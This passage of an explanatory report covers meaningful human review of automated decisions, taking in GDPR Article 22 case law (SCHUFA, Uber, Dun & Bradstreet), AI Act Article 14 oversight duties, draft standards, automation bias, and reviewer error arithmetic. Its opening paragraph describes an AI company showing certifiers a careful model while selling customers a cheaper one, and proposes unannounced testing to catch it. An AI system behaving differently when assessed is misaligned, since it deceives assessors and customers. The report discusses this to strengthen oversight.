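The lesson of PIP applies most directly to certificates for management systems, such as ISO/IEC 42001. An AI company could show its assessor a careful version of a model and sell customers a cheaper one. The switch would be easier than PIP's because there would be no barrels of gel to hide. An assessor could guard against it by testing unannounced through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers with the approved version's.

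TRUSTe is a looser parallel because visitors took its voluntary seal on trust, while a business buying AI can ask to see the scope of a certificate. Testing whether AI certificates also attract the worse companies would require an independent measure of how certified and uncertified products behave, as SiteAdvisor provided for websites.

One arrangement in the AI Act partly resembles the Gujarat model. When the Commission's AI Office delegates an assessment to a notified body, the provider still pays, but if the Office picks the assessor, assessors can't win the work by being lenient with the provider.

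## When does the law count a person's review of an automated decision as meaningful?

New York City's hiring law covers only software that largely decides for the employer, so an employer can escape it by giving people a bigger role on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has a similar threshold. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a person's involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful. According to the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

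### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example, which fits an employer whose ranking system rejects 340 of 400 applicants before anyone reads their applications. The article is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted it as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), so an employer can break it even if no applicant objects.

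As an exception, an organisation may leave a decision to a machine if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The employer with 400 applicants would struggle to use these exceptions. The EU authorities accept in their guidelines that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. But a recruiter who spent five minutes on each application could read all 400 in under a week. Consent is also doubtful, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse.

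The employer therefore has a strong reason to claim that a recruiter made the decision. If the claim holds, neither Article 22 nor the GDPR's specific duty to explain the logic of an automated decision applies. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn that people may learn very little about the many decisions in which a human has a nominal part. Their title, *Humanwashing*, is their term for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safer than it is. The GDPR's general rules, such as the duty to keep personal data accurate, protect the applicant whether or not a recruiter made the decision.

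### Authority, competence and relevant data

The authorities' guidelines rule out a "token gesture" but give little detail. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft the Dutch data protection authority published for comment, explains what the test means in practice.

The draft requires that reviewers have the authority to overrule the software and use it when necessary. In one example, a monitoring system reports an employee to a manager for underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change it. Reviewers may also hold back because their employer punishes mistakes harshly, or because the workplace is so hierarchical that they don't feel free to disagree.

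A competent reviewer knows how to make the decision and understands roughly how the software reaches its results. The draft suggests asking whether the reviewer could decide without the software. The organisation may need a team if, for example, one person can't master both a medical question and the algorithm.

The relevant data can include facts the software never received. A system might flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late after a dentist appointment, or treat a misplaced comma in an amount as a sign of fraud. A reviewer who sees only the system's data may repeat its mistake. The authority warns that the decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to decide whether other information matters.

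The draft also covers working conditions. It sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns that less time makes a review less meaningful. The order of information matters too, since people tend to rely too heavily on what they see first. Suppose an interviewer doubts an applicant's leadership skills, but software has scored them 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer may accept the score because it seems easier to defend than a personal impression.

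*Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, July 2025), which announced the final guidance, confirms that a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22. The guidance is educational, so following it does not guarantee that a court will agree.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

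The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The woman took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it is, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It worked through three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
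- **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA calculated the score automatically from personal data.
- **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so would not have to explain its score. The bank would have to explain its decision if that was automated, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant could be left without an explanation.

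The Dutch government told the Eerste Kamer (2025), the country's senate, that under the ruling Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final decision, if that decision depends mainly on the automated score.

The Court didn't set a percentage for "strongly", and it had no need to examine what a bank employee does with a score. The judgment covers a bank that follows low scores in almost all cases because its staff never question them. If a bank follows them just as often because its staff carefully assess each applicant themselves and usually reach the same result, it could argue that the score plays no determining role, though it would need good evidence.

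The same reasoning could apply to the ranking system if the employer nearly always interviews the top 60. But the software company would often process applications on the employer's behalf, so the employer would be responsible for both the ranking and the rejection, leaving no gap in responsibility between two companies for the Court to close. The broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on that gap, however, and a rank of 130th that almost always leads to a rejection affects the applicant just as a low credit score does.

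### Uber: one procedure, two verdicts

The ride-hailing company Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first flagged suspicious activity. Internal protocols then required two employees of a risk team to look at other facts and circumstances before confirming the fraud.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's review procedure as meaningful human intervention. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court relied on Uber's explanation of the procedure, including the rule that two employees had to agree.

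The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court also found no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver before deciding on a permanent deactivation. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court as finding that Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act".

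The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court found that the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a person had actually intervened.

This standard is fairly easy to meet. An interview gives the reviewer information the software lacks, but the reviewer may have already decided. The ruling is still more demanding than the first one, because the court looked at what Uber's staff did for each driver. The court also left it to Uber to supply the evidence. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, had a similar problem with software that selects cases for checking. It reports the data protection authority's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet demonstrate it.

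### The fine of 2026

A later case concerned decisions that, according to the regulator, Uber made without any human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million after a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, explains that Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently.

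Uber plans to appeal. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it has never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters).

How temporary suspensions are treated matters most when designing a review. A suspended driver loses income even if an employee restores the account a few days later. In the regulator's view, the suspension is itself a decision, so a person has to be involved before it takes effect.

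Further rulings may follow from a 2026 collective claim, in which the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating trips automatically. Uber makes these decisions too often for an employee to examine each one, so a ruling for the foundation would require Uber to rely on an exception or change the system.

### What the person affected can find out

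People can hardly challenge a decision, or show that a review was a formality, without knowing how the decision was made. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

The Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it insufficient. An Austrian court had ordered the agency to give her meaningful information, but she could not get the order enforced. The Vienna court hearing her case asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

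The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might instead tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. For the ranking system, such an explanation could be: "You came 130th, but without the four-year career gap you would have come 55th." The applicant could then argue that the gap should not have counted.

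The agency had objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that the agency must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's. National law may not automatically exclude access when a company claims a trade secret.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled similarly in 2023 in the cases against Uber and a competitor, Ola. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weights at an aggregated level. But the court limited the right to decisions covered by Article 22. The Austrian data protection authority had applied it in 2020 to a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can be crucial even if a person makes the final decision.

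On the Amsterdam reading, the driver Uber had interviewed got less information than the others because a person had been involved. Metikoš feared that the AI Act would not help, since the Commission's draft gave the people affected no right to an explanation. The final Act includes that right in Article 86, which covers most types of listed high-risk system. People can ask the deployer what role the system played in a decision, whether or not a person was involved.

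### The British test and the EU's proposed change

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, as the ranking system does. The government can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

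The new wording puts the regulators' idea into the statute but doesn't specify how much a reviewer must do. Wilson and colleagues note that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, insists that "human input needs to be meaningful", but that few organisations make clear how they achieve this. Under the office's guidance on AI, which is close to the European test, reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh it up, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account, rather than apply it routinely.

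The EU and the UK differ more in what happens when a review fails the test than in the test itself. In the EU, an employer with only a token review needs one of the three exceptions to let the software decide. In the UK, an employer may generally let the software decide as long as it tells applicants about the decision, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

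The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, which would present Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would weaken the argument that an employer with 400 applications doesn't need the software. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so a token review would still not count as meaningful. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that postponed parts of the AI Act.

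### Three recruiters

Suppose three recruiters, Anna, Ben and Carla, each use the ranking system to choose 60 of 400 applicants. All three are experienced, and their employer allows them to change the ranking.

Anna looks at the list for a few seconds and clicks "approve". Nobody gets an interview or a rejection without her click, so she is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, which includes even a routine sign-off. But she has considered no data about any applicant, so her review is a token gesture, and the employer has almost certainly taken 400 solely automated decisions.

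Ben accepts the top 60 and rereads the 340 rejected applications. This is sensible because a rejection is the outcome most likely to harm an applicant. If he reads each application properly and moves up anyone the system underrated, his review is probably meaningful for those he rejects. At two minutes each, the review would take more than 11 hours. If the employer gives him one afternoon, he has about 40 seconds per application, and a court might reasonably doubt that he considered the relevant data.

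If the number of interviews is fixed, Ben also has to remove someone from the shortlist for every applicant he moves up. If he drops whoever is ranked 60th, the software's ranking determines who loses the interview, and Ben has never read that application. To make that decision himself, he would have to compare the two applicants.

Carla reads all 400 applications and picks 60 before she sees the software's ranking. Her review has the strongest claim to being meaningful because the software can't have influenced her choice. The Dutch draft recommends that reviewers decide some cases before seeing the output, to test whether they have enough room for their own judgement.

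What Carla does next still matters. If she rereads the applications where her judgment differs from the software's ranking, she is using the software as a second opinion. If she adopts the ranking whenever they differ, perhaps because her manager wants a written justification for every departure from it, her opinion never affects the outcome. Her shortlist would then be the same as Anna's, even though she had spent a week reading applications.

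### Powers, conduct or results?

A court that looked only at the recruiters' powers could judge all three reviews the same way, since each recruiter may overrule the ranking. The Amsterdam District Court came close to this approach when it accepted Uber's description of its procedure. The advantage of this approach is that an employer can write the rules, train its recruiters and know in advance whether it complies.

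Reviewers may have the power to change an automated decision but not use it. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, a system sorted unemployed people into three categories. Job centre advisers could formally change the category, but they had too many cases and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

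The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the reviewers' conduct in each case, so it could reach different conclusions about drivers who had gone through the same procedure. This suits a law about individual decisions, because an applicant whose CV nobody read isn't helped by the recruiter having read someone else's. But conduct is hard to prove. A log can record that a recruiter had an application open for two minutes, but not that he was thinking about it, and an employer that knows courts look for interviews or written reasons can produce them as a formality.

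The results of human review are harder to fake than the review itself. In SCHUFA, the Court relied on the finding that a low score almost always led to a refusal, without needing to know what powers the bank's staff had. The EDPS goes further in its paper, which it says is not a legal interpretation. It defines oversight as meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions. It also suggests that organisations should presume a process is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

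This is a good aim for an organisation, but an awkward legal test, because Article 22 concerns whether a person took the decision, not how good it was. Carla could read every application carefully and still choose worse candidates than the software, yet it would be odd to conclude that no human had taken the decision.

The most workable approach is probably to require, as a minimum, that the reviewer has the power to change the decision, since a review can't be meaningful without it, and then to look for evidence of what the reviewer did in the individual case. Regulators can use the overall results of reviews to decide where to look. An employer whose recruiters have followed an automated ranking 4,000 times in a row should have to explain why, but there may be an innocent explanation.

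### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The easiest result to measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer overrides. Suppose the system recommends an interview or a rejection for each of 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter changes ten of these recommendations. The override rate is 1% in each of these situations:

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors the recruiter corrects | Correct recommendations the recruiter spoils | Errors left at the end |
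|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, careful recruiter | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, passive recruiter | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Good system, careless recruiter | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the recruiter corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct recommendations, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. A regulator can't work out *e*, *c* and *f* from this rate alone. It would also need to know how often the system is wrong, and in recruitment people may not agree on which recommendations are wrong.

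A comparison can help show whether recruiters really agree with the system, without settling who is right. The employer could ask recruiters to judge a random sample of 200 applications without seeing the system's recommendations. If they disagree with the system on 30 of these (15%) but override only 1% of the recommendations they see, the recommendations are probably changing their minds or discouraging them from objecting. If they disagree on only about 1% of the sample, the low override rate reflects real agreement.

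Close cases also help show whether the recruiter is judging independently. Perhaps 250 of the 400 applicants clearly lack a required qualification. Any recruiter would reject them, so agreement with the system on these applicants is little evidence either way. Decisions on the applicants ranked between 40th and 80th are more informative, because small differences in judgement there decide who gets an interview.

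A high rate of changed recommendations doesn't reliably show good review either. Recruiters who change 30% of the recommendations may be correcting a bad system, or they may be passing over applicants with foreign names whom the system had ranked fairly. If a regulator treated a 5% rate as proof of meaningful review, an employer could reach it by telling Anna to change every twentieth recommendation without reading the application.

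## What must a high-risk system give the person who oversees it?

A high-risk AI system must give the person who oversees it enough information to understand and monitor it, and the means to override or stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act places this duty on the provider. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint people who can use what the provider supplies.

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a person really took the decision, though much depends on that question under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission confirmed in draft guidelines of May 2026 that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person is involved in the decisions. The employer therefore can't avoid Articles 14 and 26 by having a recruiter like Carla read every application first.

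### Five abilities

Oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't use a human reviewer to make up for bad data. The *Article 14 Human Oversight* page reproduces the article and notes that its wording has not changed since the EU adopted the Act.

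The provider must enable the overseer to do five things:

- Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions. A recruiter should know if the ranking system often misreads foreign qualifications.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance that the applicant is qualified, or a better application than 80% of the others.
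- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A recruiter disregards the ranking by choosing without it, and overrides it by moving the applicant in 75th place onto the shortlist. The recruiter might reverse the output by withdrawing a rejection the system has already sent, but this is the least reliable of the three powers because the applicant may have taken another job by then.

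A stop button should also leave the system in a safe state. If the ranking system halts halfway through sending its rejections, only some applicants will have an answer. A safer design would hold the unsent emails and keep every application available. Software that controls water pumps needs more care, since switching off the pumps could leave a hospital without water. Its safe state might be steady pressure under manual control.

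The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. This flexibility is reasonable in a law that covers both exam marking and power grids, but it leaves room for a provider and an inspector to disagree about how much the recruiter needs to know.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a specific requirement for remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, because the phone only confirms that the user is its owner. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

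If a football stadium may lawfully use face recognition to find banned fans, two guards must separately check any face match the system reports before anyone turns the visitor away. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that "separately" means two independent confirmations, so one guard can't just countersign the other's.

Two guards will wrongly confirm far fewer false matches if they judge independently. If each would confirm one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If the second guard signs whatever the first has approved, the rate stays at one in ten. Even careful guards can make the same mistake, though. If five in every hundred false matches are lookalikes who would fool anybody, at least those five will get through.

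The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An authority can't decide this on its own. One practical reason for the exception is that a small border post may not have two trained officers on every shift. But a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Other provisions of the Act still prohibit police from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision with adverse legal effects.

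### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

The provider has to identify the oversight measures before it sells the system. It builds some of them in, where that is technically feasible, and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. The German engineering association VDE sets out the division in VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). Applied to the ranking system, it looks roughly like this:

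| | Software company (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the ranking | Designs a clear interface and explains the system's limits in the instructions | Appoints recruiters with the right competence and training |
| Changing the ranking | Builds the function for moving applicants | Gives recruiters the authority and support to use it |
| Suitable data | States which kinds of job and application the system is for | Checks that the data it enters are relevant and sufficiently representative |
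| Something goes wrong | Provides ways to monitor and stop the system | Monitors it and suspends its use if a risk arises |

Either company can undermine the other's work. An override function is useless if a manager punishes recruiters for using it, and a well-trained recruiter can't correct a ranking the software has locked.

The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives more practical advice. Under it, the deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets, and the provider builds the controls for each level. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person approve each action in advance, because damage to someone's rights can be hard to undo. In its example, a doctor checks every dose that an insulin system proposes before the patient takes it.

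A doctor can approve each new dose if the system proposes one once a week. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, and the patient could be waiting for insulin while the doctor slept. The Act doesn't require advance approval for every high-risk system, so the provider of such a pump would have to find another way to keep the patient safe.

### The draft European standard

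JTC 21 is writing a standard, prEN 18229-3, that should give providers a more definite way to meet Article 14. It first planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight in one document, but the Serbian standards institute's register, ISS (2026), lists a separate project from March 2026. The British edition of the draft came out on 30 July, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the German edition followed on 7 August. The German public enquiry closed on 7 October.

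The document is still a draft, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. In Germany the draft costs at least €105.20, but CEN-CENELEC's contents pages are free. BSI's comment site also has a function for reading the draft.

The contents pages list three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Separate clauses cover functions to disregard, override and reverse an output and to reach a safe state. Others cover reaction time, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers the independence and competence of reviewers and technical means of preventing the use of unreviewed identifications.

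The titles show which subjects the committee chose, but not what it requires for each. "Reaction timeframe" could introduce a limit in seconds or only an instruction to consider timing. The choice is still informative because Article 14 doesn't mention reaction time or overload.

An international committee is preparing ISO/IEC 42105, "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems" (DIN, *Information technology*, 2025). The project began in August 2023, the draft dates from November 2025, and the German enquiry on it closed in February 2026.

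The two documents differ mainly in purpose. The European draft contains requirements as well as guidance, and an annex matches its clauses to the AI Act. The international document contains only guidance, which a provider anywhere could use when designing an interface. An assessor would have trouble certifying a product against it because it sets no requirements. It would also give no presumption of conformity in the EU.

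The Commission may help fill the gap before the European standard is ready. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, it planned to develop guidelines during 2026 on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers.

### When the person is too slow

A person can prevent harm only if they can notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs:

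*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

Suppose an AI system controls the pumps in a town's water network. A fault makes the pressure rise, and a pipe will burst after three minutes. The operator needs 10 seconds to notice the alarm, 60 seconds to work out which pump is responsible and whether the sensor is right, and 20 seconds to stop the pump. These steps take 90 seconds, which leaves 90 seconds to spare. The time to act has to include the time the pump takes to slow down after the operator presses the button.

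The margin disappears if three pumps fail at once. The operator notices all three alarms after 10 seconds but must handle them one at a time, taking 80 seconds for each. The first pump stops after 90 seconds and the second after 170. The third would stop after 250 seconds, 70 seconds after its pipe bursts.

A better interface could solve this. If the alarm showed which pump was at fault and confirmed the reading with a second sensor, the operator might need only 20 seconds to understand each problem. All three pumps would then stop within 130 seconds. The provider could also limit how fast the software may raise the pressure, which would give the operator more time. A third option is to require approval for large changes, as long as the delay does no harm.

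Continuous monitoring and alerts can't prevent a sudden surge from bursting a pipe in two seconds, because nobody can react that fast. The protection has to work without a person, for example through a relief valve or a hard limit on pressure. According to *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

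In such a system, engineers still choose the limit before the pumps start, and the operator examines the records afterwards. This review can prevent the next burst but not the one that has just happened, so it is a poor substitute for the relief valve. Reviewing records afterwards makes more sense where the harm builds up slowly or is reversible.

These calculations also assume that the alarm goes off. An engineer can fairly easily set an alarm for high pressure, but there may be no alarm when the ranking system starts to underrate applicants with career gaps, and the recruiter may need weeks of data to notice.

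In recruitment, at least, the provider and the employer largely control how much time the recruiter has to review decisions. The recruiter can't stop 340 rejections that the software sends the moment the post closes, but would have time to spend two minutes on each application if the software held the rejections for three working days.

### Awareness of bias, but not its causes

Time and a working override button do not help much if the recruiter trusts the ranking too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their paper, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticises the article for requiring only that the provider enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias, not that anyone reduce it.

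Research links automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, to many things, including tiredness, workload, training, the difficulty of the task, the design of the screen, and whether people have to answer for their decisions. An on-screen warning about the tendency changes none of these, so a provider that displays one has not necessarily done enough. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the employer controls the workload, but only the provider has a duty on automation bias under Article 14.

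Ben, the recruiter, has one afternoon for 340 applications, or about 40 seconds each. He may know all about automation bias and still follow the ranking, because that is too little time to form his own opinion.

The Act is somewhat stronger than the word "aware" suggests. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, a provider must check whether its measures work. They also think the deployer's duty under Article 26 to provide competence, training and support plausibly includes making overseers aware of the bias. An employer that allows 40 seconds per application might therefore be failing to give the "necessary support". But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements oversight, so an authority could find it hard to insist on a second recruiter.

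Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because a recruiter can also make a mistake without the machine's influence. Re-creating the whole process as an experiment would often cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or check time stamps for signs that reviewers weren't paying attention.

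Experts may not agree on which decisions were wrong. In one of the article's examples, a provider tests for fairness with the four-fifths rule. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so it narrowly fails. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, not the provider's threshold.

A law that required providers to reduce automation bias could also do harm. The easiest way for a provider to stop recruiters from following the ranking too often is to make them distrust it, perhaps by adding a caveat to every result. Recruiters would then reject good recommendations as well as bad ones, which would harm the employer and the applicants whom the system had ranked correctly. People sometimes trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Psychologists call this opposite error algorithm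 aversion, and the Act doesn't mention it.

Some systems are exempt from Article 14. A provider can declare its product not high-risk if, for example, the product only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and isn't meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still over-rely on such a product, and that no authority checks the provider's judgement before the product goes on sale. The ranking company can't use this exception because its system profiles people, and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

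### Does the draft standard answer the criticism?

Laux and Ruschemeier wanted the future standard to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that providers would have to keep up with the evidence. They thought that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be a "gold standard", but expected standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost.

The draft appears to go further on that point than they expected. Under the heading "Automation bias and human factors", it has one clause on awareness and another on testing. The clause titles don't show who has to run the test, whether it is compulsory, or how much over-reliance is too much. Together the clauses take up less than a page, compared with about two pages for biometric identification. Length is a crude measure, though, since a single sentence could require a demanding test.

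AESIA's guide describes a possible test. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether its staff notice. For example, the insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor should reject and correct the dose. AESIA wants this mode to run only in test environments, since a planted error in real use could hurt someone. The drawback is that a doctor who knows it is a test may be more careful than usual.

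The draft seems less likely to improve working conditions. CEN-CENELEC intends it mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and no clause title refers to staffing or to the state of research. But it has clauses on overload and on oversight measures for the deployer to implement, which could affect working conditions indirectly. For example, the ranking company's instructions could limit each recruiter to reviewing 100 applications a day, and Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions.

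The company has a commercial reason not to set such a limit. With a limit of 100 applications a day, the employer needs four working days to review 400 applicants, and a competitor could promise to do it in one. Unless the standard makes every provider justify its limit with evidence from real reviewers, the systems with the most optimistic instructions may well sell best.

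## Do human reviewers catch a system's errors, and what helps them?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's errors, but they also overrule correct decisions, and they can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong decisions, which removes 20 errors, but also overrides 10% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 95. The total rises from 50 errors to 125.

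### When does a review pay off?

The result depends on the same three numbers as the override rate: the system's error rate *e*, the share *c* of errors the reviewer corrects, and the share *f* of correct decisions the reviewer spoils. After the review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The review helps only if this is lower than *e*, which means that (1 − *e*)*f* must be smaller than *ec*. Dividing both sides by *ef* gives the break-even condition:

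*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, but the reviewer's ratio is 40/10, or 4. A reviewer who corrects 40% of this system's errors makes the results worse overall if they spoil more than about 2% of its correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Ratio *c*/*f* needed to break even | Highest *f* a reviewer can afford if *c* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
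| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on its decisions. A recruiter who corrects 40% of a system's errors and spoils 5% of its correct decisions would reduce the errors of a system that is wrong 20% of the time, but increase the errors of one that is wrong 5% of the time.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If leaving an error in place does five times as much harm as introducing one, the required ratio falls from 19 to 3.8, and the reviewer in the example barely does more good than harm.

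Sending the reviewer only the doubtful cases also helps. Suppose the system can flag 100 of its 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The error rate in this group is 30%, so the required ratio is only 2.3. The same reviewer would correct 12 errors and spoil 7 correct decisions, and the total would fall from 50 errors to 45.

### Better than people alone, worse than the best

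*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments with older kinds of AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023, before trials with language models became common. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

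On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which is a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

The right comparison depends on the decision being made. If an employer's recruiters now read every application and it is considering buying the ranking system, it should compare recruiters using the software with recruiters working alone. If the software would otherwise decide by itself and the recruiter is there as a safeguard, the employer should compare recruiters using the software with the software alone. Many of the reviewers in these experiments made the results worse than the software's own.

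The results varied widely, and the strongest predictor was whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding a person when the AI was better lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People classifying bird pictures scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI alone would have done better. The required ratio was about 2.7 in both tasks, but only the people classifying birds reached it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

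The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost performance when people chose between fixed options, as a recruiter does when deciding whether to interview someone. They did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, although the average gain there was not statistically significant.

### Recruiters given fair or discriminatory advice

The AI Act relies on human oversight to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether this oversight prevents discrimination. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

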